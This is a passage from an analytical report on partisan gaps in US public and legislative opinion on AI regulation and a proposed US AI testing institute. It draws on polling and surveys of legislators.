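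The Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of company reputations, found a similar change. It scored OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans. Anthropic, first included in 2026, had a party gap of 1 point. Its dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of AI may have hurt its reputation among Republicans, but nobody can tell from one year of data.

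People who distrust AI tend to want more rules. Vigers and Lall report that 30% of those who favoured keeping safety and security rules trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. Distrust may make people want rules, or people who already favour regulation may be more willing to believe bad things about the technology.

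Trust in companies fits the party gap on regulation in general better than the gap on government testing. If it explained the gap on testing, Democrats should have moved ahead of Republicans as they lost confidence in the industry. Instead, the Democratic lead in support for writing the US institute into law fell from 15 points in January 2025 to 1 point in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute changed its question between those polls, so the comparison is imperfect, but the drop still counts against this explanation.

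The effect of voters' opinions of AI companies on the party divide is hard to separate from the effect of their opinions of the president. AI companies have worked closely with the Trump administration, and voters may have changed their opinion of the companies because of their opinion of Trump.

### Low familiarity

Republicans say they know slightly less about AI than Democrats do. In the summer of 2026, 72% of Republicans told Annenberg they had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 81% of Democrats. This fits the polls on the US institute, in which the party gap almost disappeared once fewer Republicans were unsure.

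Many people also seem to have no settled opinion about who should be in charge. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust to run advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above," although 78% had rated oversight of the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10. Of those who chose an institution or no oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. This might help the US institute, a government body that works with companies by agreement, but respondents might like it less if it were described only as a federal agency.

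Opinions about AI are also fairly changeable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. Their two answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the difference probably comes from careless answering rather than a change of mind.

Low familiarity cannot explain every gap between the parties. In Annenberg's surveys, at most 3% of either party were unsure whether the government had done enough about AI, yet the parties were more than 20 points apart. Low familiarity also does not predict which party will be ahead, but it may make people rely more on clues in the question, such as the name of a president.

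Annenberg's spring survey shows how strong such a clue can be. The pollster asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. This was the smallest gap of the eight, but far larger than the 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little. The Harris question was partly about the candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clue.

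Neither party had a secure lead on AI in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* showed Democrats with a significant advantage. If voters come to see AI as a Democratic issue, Republicans may become less willing to support the institute, whatever it is called.

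### Why officials may divide differently from voters

Officials have more reasons than voters to follow a party line. They know what their leaders and donors want, and they vote on whole bills. A voter can tell a pollster that testing is a good idea without taking a side on state AI laws, but a member of Congress may have to vote on both in the same bill.

Officials can also agree more easily than voters because they can change the proposal. They can remove a disputed word, postpone an argument about money or leave mandatory rules for another bill. A poll respondent has to accept or reject the proposal as the pollster worded it.

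In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined AI regulations that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed. They found broad support from both parties, which they attribute partly to the absence of an established party position. Legislators could listen to academic experts, choose flexible rules and steer a bill towards a policy area where the parties already agreed. Republicans in Congress who present the US institute as a way to compete with China are similarly linking it to an area where the parties already agree.

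The study probably overstates the agreement. Only about 2% of the legislators it contacted took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The study also examined only regulations that had become law, and bills that divide the parties are less likely to pass.

The researchers think cooperation has become harder since then because AI has become tied to issues the parties already disagree on, lobbyists are better organized, and legislators have moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The researchers did not test these explanations in an experiment.

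Support for regulating AI among American local officials grew faster than a gradual hardening of party positions would suggest. In one survey, it rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, a larger increase than among Democrats, who remained more supportive. Biden was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the rise. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the share of officials who expected AI's overall impact to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Growing concern about AI is a plausible cause, though the survey shows only that concern and support for regulation rose together.

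Members of Congress have divided less on the institute than voters have on regulation in general. The House Science Committee approved its bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, while Annenberg found Democratic and Republican voters 22 points apart on whether the government had done enough. But the committee was voting on a voluntary testing body with a modest budget. When voters were asked the closest equivalent question, whether to write the institute into law, they were 1 point apart by party.
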